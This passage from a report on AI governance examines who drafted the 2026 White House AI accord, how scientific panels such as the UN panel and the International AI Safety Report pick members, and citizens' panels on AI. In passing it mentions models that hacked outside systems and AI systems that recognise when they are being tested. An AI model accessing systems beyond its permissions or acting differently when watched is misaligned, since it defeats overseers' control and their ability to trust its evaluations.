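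One concrete proposal came from Amodei, who suggested that companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. He committed Anthropic to this at once, and Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. This access would address part of the inspection problem, but the company would still choose its evaluators and, unless the two agreed otherwise, decide what the evaluators could publish.

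### Who wrote the White House accord

Two weeks later six companies did sign a text, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It came out of a lunch that President Trump gave at the White House on 29 September 2026. There were 31 guests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*), whom Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, call "the world's most powerful officials and executives". A separate order of the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the term for AI in general (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), so the title does not limit the accord to machines cleverer than people.

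The first draft of the accord came from one of the companies that signed it, though Trump presented the accord as his own achievement. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a conversation at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before. Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, gives the rest of the account, drawing on Gold's report and one in Politico. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and sent round a draft before the lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests, and he and government officials helped shape the wording.

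Two news organisations cite eight anonymous sources for this, some of whom may be the same people, and their accounts agree. The text was largely finished by the time the guests sat down. The organisers of the 1975 meeting had also written the text that their guests approved, but those guests argued for three days before approving it.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign. No university, union or charity signed, and none appears in the accounts of the drafting. Residents who oppose new data centres near their homes do not appear in those accounts either, although The Straits Times' *Trump, AI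 CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump used the occasion to support building more data centres.

By then campaigners were asking for less than in 2023, when the TUC and its allies had wanted a place at Bletchley. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which advocates of AI regulation and innovation sent to Trump three weeks before the lunch, asked only to see the text of a voluntary framework for government reviews of frontier models. The framework had resulted from an executive order of 2 June, and the White House was keeping it confidential. The accord was an improvement in this respect, since Trump posted all of it on social media the same evening.

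### Auditors by New Year's Eve

The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. The accord set no penalties and at first no dates. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets the accord as making self-regulation the official American response to a series of alarming safety failures. Vance similarly said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

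On the administration's side, a task force supervises the accord. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names its leaders as the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. On 3 December its members met the six companies and settled some dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

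| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

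The accord's dates make it more exact than the 2017 principles. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether Google has hired an auditor. It will be harder to find out whether the auditor is any good. Each company hires its own, and the deadline for hiring is a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. There is no deadline for finishing the audits. Ordinary companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, but the law sets the standards for those audits, and regulators can punish a careless accountant.

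The controls are narrow in scope. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes their main aim, which is that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a form of losing control, one of Bletchley's two subjects, to which a much smaller and more commercial group had now returned. The lunch followed months of incidents, including one in which OpenAI's models hacked outside systems, so a larger meeting would very likely have discussed the same thing. The choice of subject is therefore weak evidence that short guest lists keep attention on the gravest risks. The controls don't cover jobs or discrimination, which a different list of guests would probably have raised.

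Amodei and Zuckerberg, who disagree about a good deal, both called the accord "a start". It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Until then, the Federal Trade Commission, which can take action against businesses that deceive consumers, could put pressure on companies. It might have a case against a company that publicly promised an audit and never held one, but its chairman, who helps to run the task force, would have to be willing to act against a company that had signed the president's accord.

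## Scientific panels and dialogues with named members, 2023 to 2026

The companies that signed the White House accord decided for themselves what to promise. Working out what researchers know about the risks is a different job, and four groups of scientists have taken it on since 2023. They are organised quite differently:

| Group | How it is organised | Size and reach | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
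| International AI Safety Report | An appointed chair recruits the writers, and governments nominate advisers | More than 100 experts, with nominees from 29 countries and three international bodies | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI |
| United Nations scientific panel | The Secretary-General proposes members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them | 40 members from 37 countries | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military |
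| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists meet in private and sign a statement | Small meetings, mainly of Chinese and Western scientists | Extreme risks |
| Singapore Consensus | The government hosts, and a steering committee oversees a draft that guests revise | More than 100 people from 13 countries | Technical safety research |

### A chair who picks the writers

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 wanted a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. Britain, the host, commissioned it from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat until the countries find a permanent home for the work.

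Bengio has a great deal of formal power as chair. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set the procedures for the first edition. The chair appoints the writers and senior advisers and has the final say on scope and wording. Each participating country nominates one member of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. If the panel cannot agree, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. A similar footnote could have recorded David McAllester's disagreement with the 2009 AAAI report, which he worked on but which was more sceptical about an intelligence explosion than he was.

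In the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). The United States took part at first but is not on this list. ELLIS Alicante's *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) names a senior adviser at the US Department of Commerce and the chief technology officer of Sony among the original members, so governments could evidently nominate company executives.

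For the 2026 edition, the chair chose the writers and governments chose the advisers, so the two methods can be roughly compared. The governments that nominated advisers include Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Nearly all of the 33 writers worked at institutions in North America or Europe; one exception was Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. None of the writers listed an AI developer as an employer, but 18 companies reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Thirty civil society organisations also reviewed it, none of them a trade union.

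The writers probably have more influence than the advisers, because they decide which evidence goes into the first draft. An adviser from Nairobi who thinks something is missing has to persuade them to add it. But a chair can choose people with differing views. Bengio's team included Sayash Kapoor as a writer and Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser, two Princeton computer scientists known for arguing that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did.

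As chair, Bengio also narrowed the report's scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, while the 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. He explains that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the new UN panel. The British government had given a similar reason for leaving bias and job losses off the Bletchley agenda, but the UN panel now offered a clearer candidate to cover the omitted subjects.

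### Forty places and 2,600 applicants

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The resolution calls for 40 members, balanced by region and sex, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates and members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality. Each year the panel delivers a report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments and other interested groups. The report should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it.

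Anyone except UN staff could apply. According to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, applicants for the unpaid post had to fill in a form and send a short CV, in English. The United Nations' *FAQ* reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each place. In his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, António Guterres says that two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates. He then recommended 40 people, 19 women and 21 men.

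The General Assembly voted on that list as a whole in February 2026 and approved it unchanged. Governments had written the selection criteria, but Guterres and his reviewers did most of the choosing. His position was fairly similar to Paul Berg's in 1975, except that he had to follow published rules and win majority approval for the list.

The list is much more varied than those of most earlier meetings. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Some members work outside the country they are listed under. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Hoda Heidari under Iran and Adji Bousso Dieng under Senegal, but Heidari teaches at Carnegie Mellon and Dieng at Princeton. Four of the eight members from African countries hold posts at European or North American universities. Roughly half of the panel works in Europe or North America, still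 a much smaller share than among Bengio's writers.

Company staff may serve on the panel, and its members include employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic. While the UN was still designing the panel, Oxford Martin AIGI (2025), a research group at Oxford, recommended allowing no more than three experts with industry ties in each working group, with a separate council to bring in companies' views. The resolution contains no such cap and relies instead on disclosure and the limit of two people per employer.

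### The vote and the objections

The UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the artificial intelligence panel. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Philippine newspaper The Inquirer reports that the Trump administration also objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

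The complaint about transparency is partly justified. The UN published its criteria, the number of applicants and the final names, which is more than the Future of Life Institute did for its 2017 conference. But in its account, the UN does not explain how the reviewers weighed expertise against region or sex when they cut 2,600 names to 40. Better records would probably not have persuaded the United States, though, since it mainly objected to the UN doing this work at all.

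Ukraine objected to one expert, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated, because of his ties to Russian institutions. Its delegate said that he managed a leading state-owned bank. The UN lists him in a smaller job, as managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, but an employee can have a conflict of interest without running the company. The question of a conflict of interest also arises for the member from Google DeepMind whenever the panel assesses the safety of Google's models.

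Britain voted for the list but asked the members to publish how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, a request that the panel's first report soon justified.

### Broad consensus after four months

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes its contents as a "broad consensus" and adds that nobody is expected to endorse every point. Members therefore don't have to defend a sentence they dislike, but readers cannot tell whether two members or fifteen doubted a finding.

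Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, think this defeats part of the panel's purpose, which is to document disagreement as well as consensus. They also complain that the panel has published no declarations of its members' interests. The donors' names are public (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund), but the amounts and conditions are not. Virginia Dignum had herself served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. Tucker and colleagues say they have no evidence that anybody has captured the panel, but they object that readers have no way to check.

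Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments can filter the AI panel's findings. Governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's main summaries line by line, which Tucker and colleagues regard as that body's most serious independence problem. The United Nations says the AI panel's findings need no UN review or approval, which partly answers the question. Members could still soften a passage on their own because they expect their governments to dislike it.

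The report's text does little to support a further complaint, that it puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, much as some of the panel's best-known members do in their own research, and treats existing harms thinly. The summary warns of "catastrophic outcomes" only after describing AI-made images of child abuse, deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce people's delusions, and harm to people who are already disadvantaged. Much of the evidence chapter is about unequal access to AI, the few companies that control it, misinformation and human rights. Other members' interests also match topics in the report. Sonia Livingstone studies children's rights online, and the co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist, campaigns for reliable public information, and both subjects have their own headings. The members' interests probably did affect the choice of topics, but those interests favoured several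 subjects, not only frontier risk.

Tucker and colleagues are more persuasive about the panel's evidence. The panel warns that AI developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on figures from developers and people close to them. A wider membership doesn't solve this problem, because a professor in Kampala has to use the same published figures as one in Toronto.

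### Chinese and Western scientists in private

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are smaller and much less formal. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists four sessions: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. In Shanghai, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other scientists discussed misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend, and called for international cooperation.

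Participants sign a statement. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao, for example, as a signatory in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and Hinton in Beijing and Venice. A signature is clearer than a claim of "broad consensus" because it commits a named person to the whole text, but it does not explain why anyone else declined to sign. The signatures show that prominent scientists from rival countries can agree on a text. Like the 2017 vote, they do not measure what most AI researchers think.

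The wording is also much bolder than in the two official reports. In Beijing the scientists called for "red lines", including a ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which sets out the Venice proposals, would require frontier developers to show their national authorities that a system will not cross those lines, and countries could refuse market access to developers that do not comply. The scientists could be this specific because no government had told them to stay neutral, whereas the rules of the Safety Report and the UN panel forbid policy recommendations or prescriptions.

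But the scientists attended as individuals, and only governments can close a market. The tests would also be hard to write. Two years after the Beijing session, the experts who met in Singapore still listed "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control among the things researchers need to define.

### Singapore's list of research priorities

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began as a draft by eight specialists. More than 100 participants from 11 countries commented on it in writing and at a one-day meeting, and the organisers then revised it. In May 2026, Singapore held a two-day meeting with people from 13 countries for the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe the drafting in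 some detail but not how the guests were chosen.

The steering committee grew from eight members to 14. All the original members stayed, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The newcomers included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei also contributed directly. Seven people on the list, counting organisers, gave the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation, more than gave any one company.

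The organisers did not describe a vote, a threshold or a place for dissent. They wanted to record points of broad agreement, and contributors spoke only for themselves. That omission matters less than it would for a set of rules, because adding a research topic to a list rarely hurts anybody. Bengio and Kankanhalli's team say that agreeing on research and sharing much of what is learned often "serves every party at little to no competitive cost", and compare it to Boeing and Airbus sharing information about air safety. This helps explain how American and Chinese companies could contribute to the same text while their governments were competing over AI.

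It also limits what the text can do. The organisers left policy research out of scope, yet they write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. A research agenda cannot supply those. The 2026 edition goes further in a companion report, which sets out ten principles for managing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), including that an agent should have no more access than its task requires. Developers supplied part of the material on current practice, which makes the advice more practical but may also make it less demanding than outsiders would like.

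The main readers are research funders, developers and officials. The 2026 edition adds a guide for officials that sorts the research by problem, such as cyber attacks or child safety. Funders could use the list to decide on grants, much as the NIH used the 1975 statement, but they are not required to.

### Nominated or invited

Formal nomination produced a different membership. The UN panel has more women than most of the earlier meetings had, and its members come from nearly three times as many countries as the Singapore guests. At least four of its 40 members also worked on the 2026 Safety Report, but most were new to that kind of work. The UN panel still has company employees among its authors, while Bengio recruited no writers from AI developers and used the companies as reviewers. A convenor who wants independence from industry can leave its staff off the list, but a selection committee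 needs a rule to exclude them.

Nomination made less difference to who filled the most senior roles. The UN panel's 40 members elected Bengio as a co-chair in March 2026, more than two years after Britain had appointed him to lead the Safety Report. He also sits on Singapore's steering committee with Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, all of whom advised on the Safety Report. A few eminent people keep being chosen, whoever draws up the list. They may well be the best qualified, but their agreement with one another carries less weight than agreement among separate groups would.

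The conclusions overlap as well. The Safety Report and the UN report both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for proof may act too late, and both warn that AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The Singapore list treats the same problem as urgent. The UN report has much more on languages, culture and children. The backgrounds of the panel's members may explain some of this, since the research on medical guidelines found that the professions on a panel affect its advice. But the General Assembly also gave the panel a wider scope than Bengio chose for the 2026 Safety Report. A panel of computer scientists with the same instructions might have covered many of the same subjects, though less well.

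These four groups had different instructions and shared some of their leading members, so comparing their reports can show that nomination changed who took part, but not whether it changed what they concluded. A proper test would give the same question and evidence to two panels, one nominated and one chosen by a convenor, and keep them separate until both had finished.

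## Members of the public are asked about AI, 2023 to 2026

Few of the experts who have met about AI since 2008 could say how their views compared with the public's. Polls now allow a rough comparison, at least for the United States. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a 32-country Ipsos survey the same year, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America, who were more nervous.

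These answers are hard to turn into a policy. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a ban on superintelligence, a tax on data centres or fewer chatbots at their bank. Many respondents have also probably thought about the question for less than a minute. A citizens' panel gives its members several days to consider it, but it works only if they resemble the public.

### Drawing a panel by lot

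Organisers usually begin by posting invitations to several thousand addresses picked at random. People willing to serve reply with details such as their age, sex and education. The organisers then set quotas from census figures, and a computer draws names from the volunteers until it has filled every quota, a method called stratified random selection. The final draw stops the organisers from picking the volunteers they like.

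Suppose that 30% of a region's adults are graduates, and that 8% of invited graduates volunteer but only 3% of other invited adults do. If 10,000 invitations are sent, 3,000 go to graduates, of whom 240 volunteer, and 7,000 go to non-graduates, of whom 210 volunteer. Graduates then make up more than half of the volunteers. Under the quota, they get six places on a panel of 20, so a graduate who volunteered has a 1 in 40 chance of a seat and a non-graduate who volunteered has a 1 in 15 chance.

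The quota corrects for education but not for whatever made people reply. Those 210 non-graduates are the 3% who opened the letter, had free weekends and thought somebody might listen to them. Paying members and covering childcare brings in some of the others. Quotas for one trait at a time can also miss combinations, so a panel may have the right number of women and of disabled people but no disabled women. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) reports that researchers on an EU project want organisers to account for such overlaps.

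Without quotas, a small random panel can miss whole groups by chance. If a group makes up a share *p* of the population, a panel of *n* people has no member from it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 10% group, that probability is about 31% with a panel of 11 and about 1 in 38,000 with a panel of 100.

| Group's share of the population | Chance of no member on a panel of 11 | Panel of 60 | Panel of 100 |
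|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 0.2% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 57% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 80% | 30% | 13% |

A quota would guarantee the 10% group a seat on the panel of 11, but the person in that seat would have to represent many people who may disagree with one another. The 2% group's proportional share would be about a fifth of a seat.

The draw doesn't affect what the panel discusses, because the convenor still writes the question, as the city manager of Cambridge did for his review board in 1976. A panel asked how hospitals should use AI can't easily answer that they should spend the money on nurses instead. The convenor usually picks the expert witnesses too, and panel members who know little about the subject depend heavily on what those witnesses tell them. Some organisers therefore ask an advisory group, with members from opposing sides, to check the question and the choice of witnesses.

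### Eleven people in the week of the Bletchley summit

Connected by Data ran the People's Panel on AI in London during the week of the Bletchley summit. The panel had eleven members, drawn by lot to be roughly as varied as the population. They went to talks at the AI Fringe, a series of public events around the summit. Their recommendations included a global body for AI in which citizens would work alongside independent experts and governments.

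The panel had so few members that a vote of six to five would have been almost no evidence of what the country thought. It was better suited to testing whether people with no background in AI could follow the arguments and reach a view within a week, which they did.

The British government had not commissioned the panel and had no obligation to respond to it. The organisers sent out Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) two weeks after the summit. In it, they cited one write-up that mentioned the panel, from an event on AI and climate change, and asked readers to tell them about any others. One panel member said the experience had left them "with a lot of hope".

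### A thousand Americans write principles for a chatbot

AI companies can act on public advice without waiting for a law, since they decide how their own models behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a list of principles it calls a constitution. The model compares possible answers against the principles, and training makes the answers that fit them better more likely. Anthropic's staff compiled the original list, borrowing from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to help write another.

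For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues worked with a survey firm to recruit 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, though they could not match it by race. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, but it may have removed many people, since they cite a March 2023 survey in which only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it.

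Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests they thought a list of principles could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers chose statements with strong support in both groups, rather than those most popular overall. A statement's score was the share who agreed with it in one group multiplied by the share who agreed in the other. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would have about 79% support overall but would score only 0.475 (0.95 × 0.5), below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers set the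 cut-off after the vote so that the public's list would contain 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own list.

About half of the concepts in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more weight on impartial answers and on access for disabled people, and it more often told the model what to do than what to avoid. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in which list they used:

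| Test | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The ratings use the Elo scale, best known from chess. The difference in helpfulness could easily be chance. The 22-point difference in harmlessness is just large enough to be statistically significant, but it would mean that people preferred one model in only about 53 of every 100 comparisons. Huang and colleagues label the harmlessness score inconsistently, so it is a little unclear which model did better. The models differed more noticeably in manner. When a researcher asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's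 principles explained the evidence that it was real, and the other declined to answer.

A thousand people with no special training produced a list of principles that worked about as well as the company's, and better on bias. It is less certain that the model obeyed each of their principles, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing such lists, notes that earlier researchers had not investigated it.

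*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, because neither voting group could override the other, but it protects only groups that the software detects. If 5% of each group object to a statement and everyone else agrees, it scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and passes easily.

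When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it added only one principle from this research to its own constitution, about respect for disability rights. The participants could not affect anything larger because they were asked how the chatbot should behave, not whether Anthropic should build more powerful models or how fast.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. In its review of the programme, OpenAI reported that some teams had found people recruited online were more optimistic about AI and therefore readier to support what the models did. The company then set up a team to continue the work. In August 2025, it revised some passages of the document that sets out how its models should behave, after asking about 1,000 people in various countries to judge possible answers from the models. These people's judgments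 influenced the revisions, but OpenAI decided which changes to accept.

### When governments ask

Governments can ask the public about more than chatbots, and they can make laws. Belgium convened 60 residents, chosen by lot, to discuss AI over three weekends between February and April 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU. They produced general advice for Belgian and European politicians, but it came too late for the European Parliament's vote in March to approve the EU's main AI law.

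Taiwan got more concrete results from consulting the public. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers, asking for help with scam advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities. From those who replied it selected about 450 people who resembled the population, and they discussed the problem online in small groups. They favoured making platforms verify who was paying for an advertisement and holding them liable if they failed to. The legislature passed a law with similar requirements that July. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, has become a well-known advocate of the method, and Frazier (2026) interviewed her about it in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. But the question was narrow and largely uncontroversial, and the ministry already wanted a solution. A panel that asked a government to slow down its own AI industry would probably meet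 more resistance.

The newest official panel discussed AI alongside education, political accountability and preparation for crises. Its members, about 150 people from all 27 EU countries, finished three months of work on 21 November, according to AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026). The European Commission welcomed the results in *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. It says it will use them in its work, but it has had only two weeks to do so.

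### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2017 Asilomar conference, also sought people outside the industry, but did not select them by lot. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes about 90 guests at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026, among them church leaders, union representatives, conservative academics and left-wing campaigners. None knew in advance who else was coming. Those who spoke to Nguyen said Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, had invited them. The institute kept the guest list private, so outsiders know less about this meeting than about the one in 2017.

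The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that corporate interests came to dominate such events "just by nature of their size and weight and funding capabilities". The resulting text is much tougher than the 2017 principles. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) puts the number of principles at 33, while AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) puts it at 34. They include compulsory labels for bots, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms. Criminal liability would hardly have reached 90% support in 2017, when about a third of the guests worked for businesses. But no AI developer has promised to follow the new principles.

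Even the least popular position won the approval of 94% of the guests in New Orleans. That figure has the same weakness as the 90% threshold of 2017, since it depends on who was invited. The institute also wrote the preamble itself, according to its page for the meeting, *Keep The Future Human* (2026).

The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of 42 supporting organisations, roughly half of which work mainly on AI or other technology. Others have large memberships, such as the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' union, could not get to New Orleans but helped to draft the text. She thought that an alliance with churches and political opponents could put more pressure on lawmakers than a single union could. She is probably right, and a randomly chosen panel lacks this power because its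 members go home and have no organisation behind them.

But an endorsement shows what an organisation's leaders support, and its members may not agree, since people join a teachers' union for many reasons other than AI. Endorsements are also easy to overstate. The institute at first told Nguyen's publication, The Verge, that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had signed, but the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. Ekō's online petition, *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026), is collecting signatures from the public, with a goal of one million, but the people who sign it will be those who already agreed.

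Javorsky accepted that a room of campaigners might not be representative, and said the institute had to test the principles on "real people". In February it surveyed 1,004 likely voters. Nguyen reported 69% support for the least popular principle, and Hardin reported 83% for the most popular. The survey is better evidence of public opinion than the guest list or the petition. But the institute asked respondents to choose between pairs of opposing statements, and the results depend heavily on the alternative offered. For example, most people will say that humanity should remain in control of AI, but they might hesitate if that meant a slower search for cancer drugs.

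### An assembly of advocates

In September 2026 the institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The institute calls it a one-day "convening of leaders & advocates", though the name suggests a citizens' assembly. Several hundred people attended, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (Javaid, 2026) gives the purpose as persuading Congress to work faster.

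The two main speakers were Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, who had advised President Trump in his first term. Both wanted stronger controls on AI, but *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports less agreement about what those controls should be. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology first, then regulate AI at home. The proposals would be hard to combine, and nobody at the event had to choose between them. A citizens' panel with the same disagreement would usually have to vote or write down both positions.

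The assembly did reach people with power. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day, and Sanders said he would introduce a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar had announced the bill before the event, so the assembly did not lead to it. Two weeks later Trump signed the White House accord, which did not slow AI development.

### Difficulty, cost and influence

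Sceptics doubt that lay people can judge a technology that its own developers struggle to explain. Anthropic's pilot gives them some support, since people who knew nothing about generative AI had trouble with the task even after the researchers tried to teach them about it. But the pilot was a short exercise on a website, whereas the Cambridge residents had four months and could question scientists from both sides. The subject also matters. Most lay people would have to rely on experts to tell them whether a model would help someone to make a virus, but a computer scientist has no special claim to decide whether an employer may let software choose whom to dismiss.

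Good panels are expensive. Britain's climate assembly of 2020, which had 108 members and met over six weekends, cost about £520,000, a lot for a charity but not for a government or a large AI company. The Future of Life Institute budgeted up to $8 million for an advertising campaign on AI in five American states, enough for roughly ten such assemblies. Delay may be a more serious problem than expense, since companies could replace the models a panel is discussing before it reports. Panels are therefore better suited to questions that outlast any one model, such as who should pay when an AI system causes harm.

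The complaint that organisers consult the public and then do as they like is harder to answer. A government or company can reduce the problem by committing itself in advance. For example, it could promise to adopt any recommendation that wins 80% support or to explain publicly within three months why it will not. This would also give people a better reason to reply to the invitation.

The most ambitious proposal, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would protect the assembly from a convenor with an interest in the answer. The mix of countries would also matter, because people in Asia are much more enthusiastic about AI than people in Europe. But if the assembly asked for slower AI development, only AI companies and national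 governments could carry out the request.

Connected by Data's campaign, *Citizens' Track on AI*, aims to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue, the UN meeting that receives the scientific panel's reports. Governments at that meeting could act on a citizens' assembly's conclusions, but they would also influence which questions it was asked.

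## Asilomar again: 2025 and 2026

The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar knew the complaints about 1975 well. Luis Campos, the historian who has described the competing accounts of the first meeting, led the planning with Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, and staff of the Science History Institute in Philadelphia. About 300 people came to "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology" on 23–26 February 2025, roughly twice as many as in 1975, and AI was one of the five themes. In April 2026 a different convenor brought more than 100 experts to Asilomar to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. Neither meeting held a vote of all participants on its conclusions.

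### Three hundred guests

Cobb writes that nearly all the participants in 1975 were white, few were women, and nobody came from China or the Global South. The organisers in 2025 sought out people from these underrepresented groups, along with social scientists, regulators, artists, members of Indigenous peoples, and campaigners for and against genetically modified crops. They also recruited a cohort of younger researchers, whom they called "next-generation leaders". Clark puts the cohort at 60, a fifth of the attendance. Sydney Brenner had noticed in 1975 that the graduate students kept quiet, but Cobb found that the younger people in 2025 started some of the most combative discussions.

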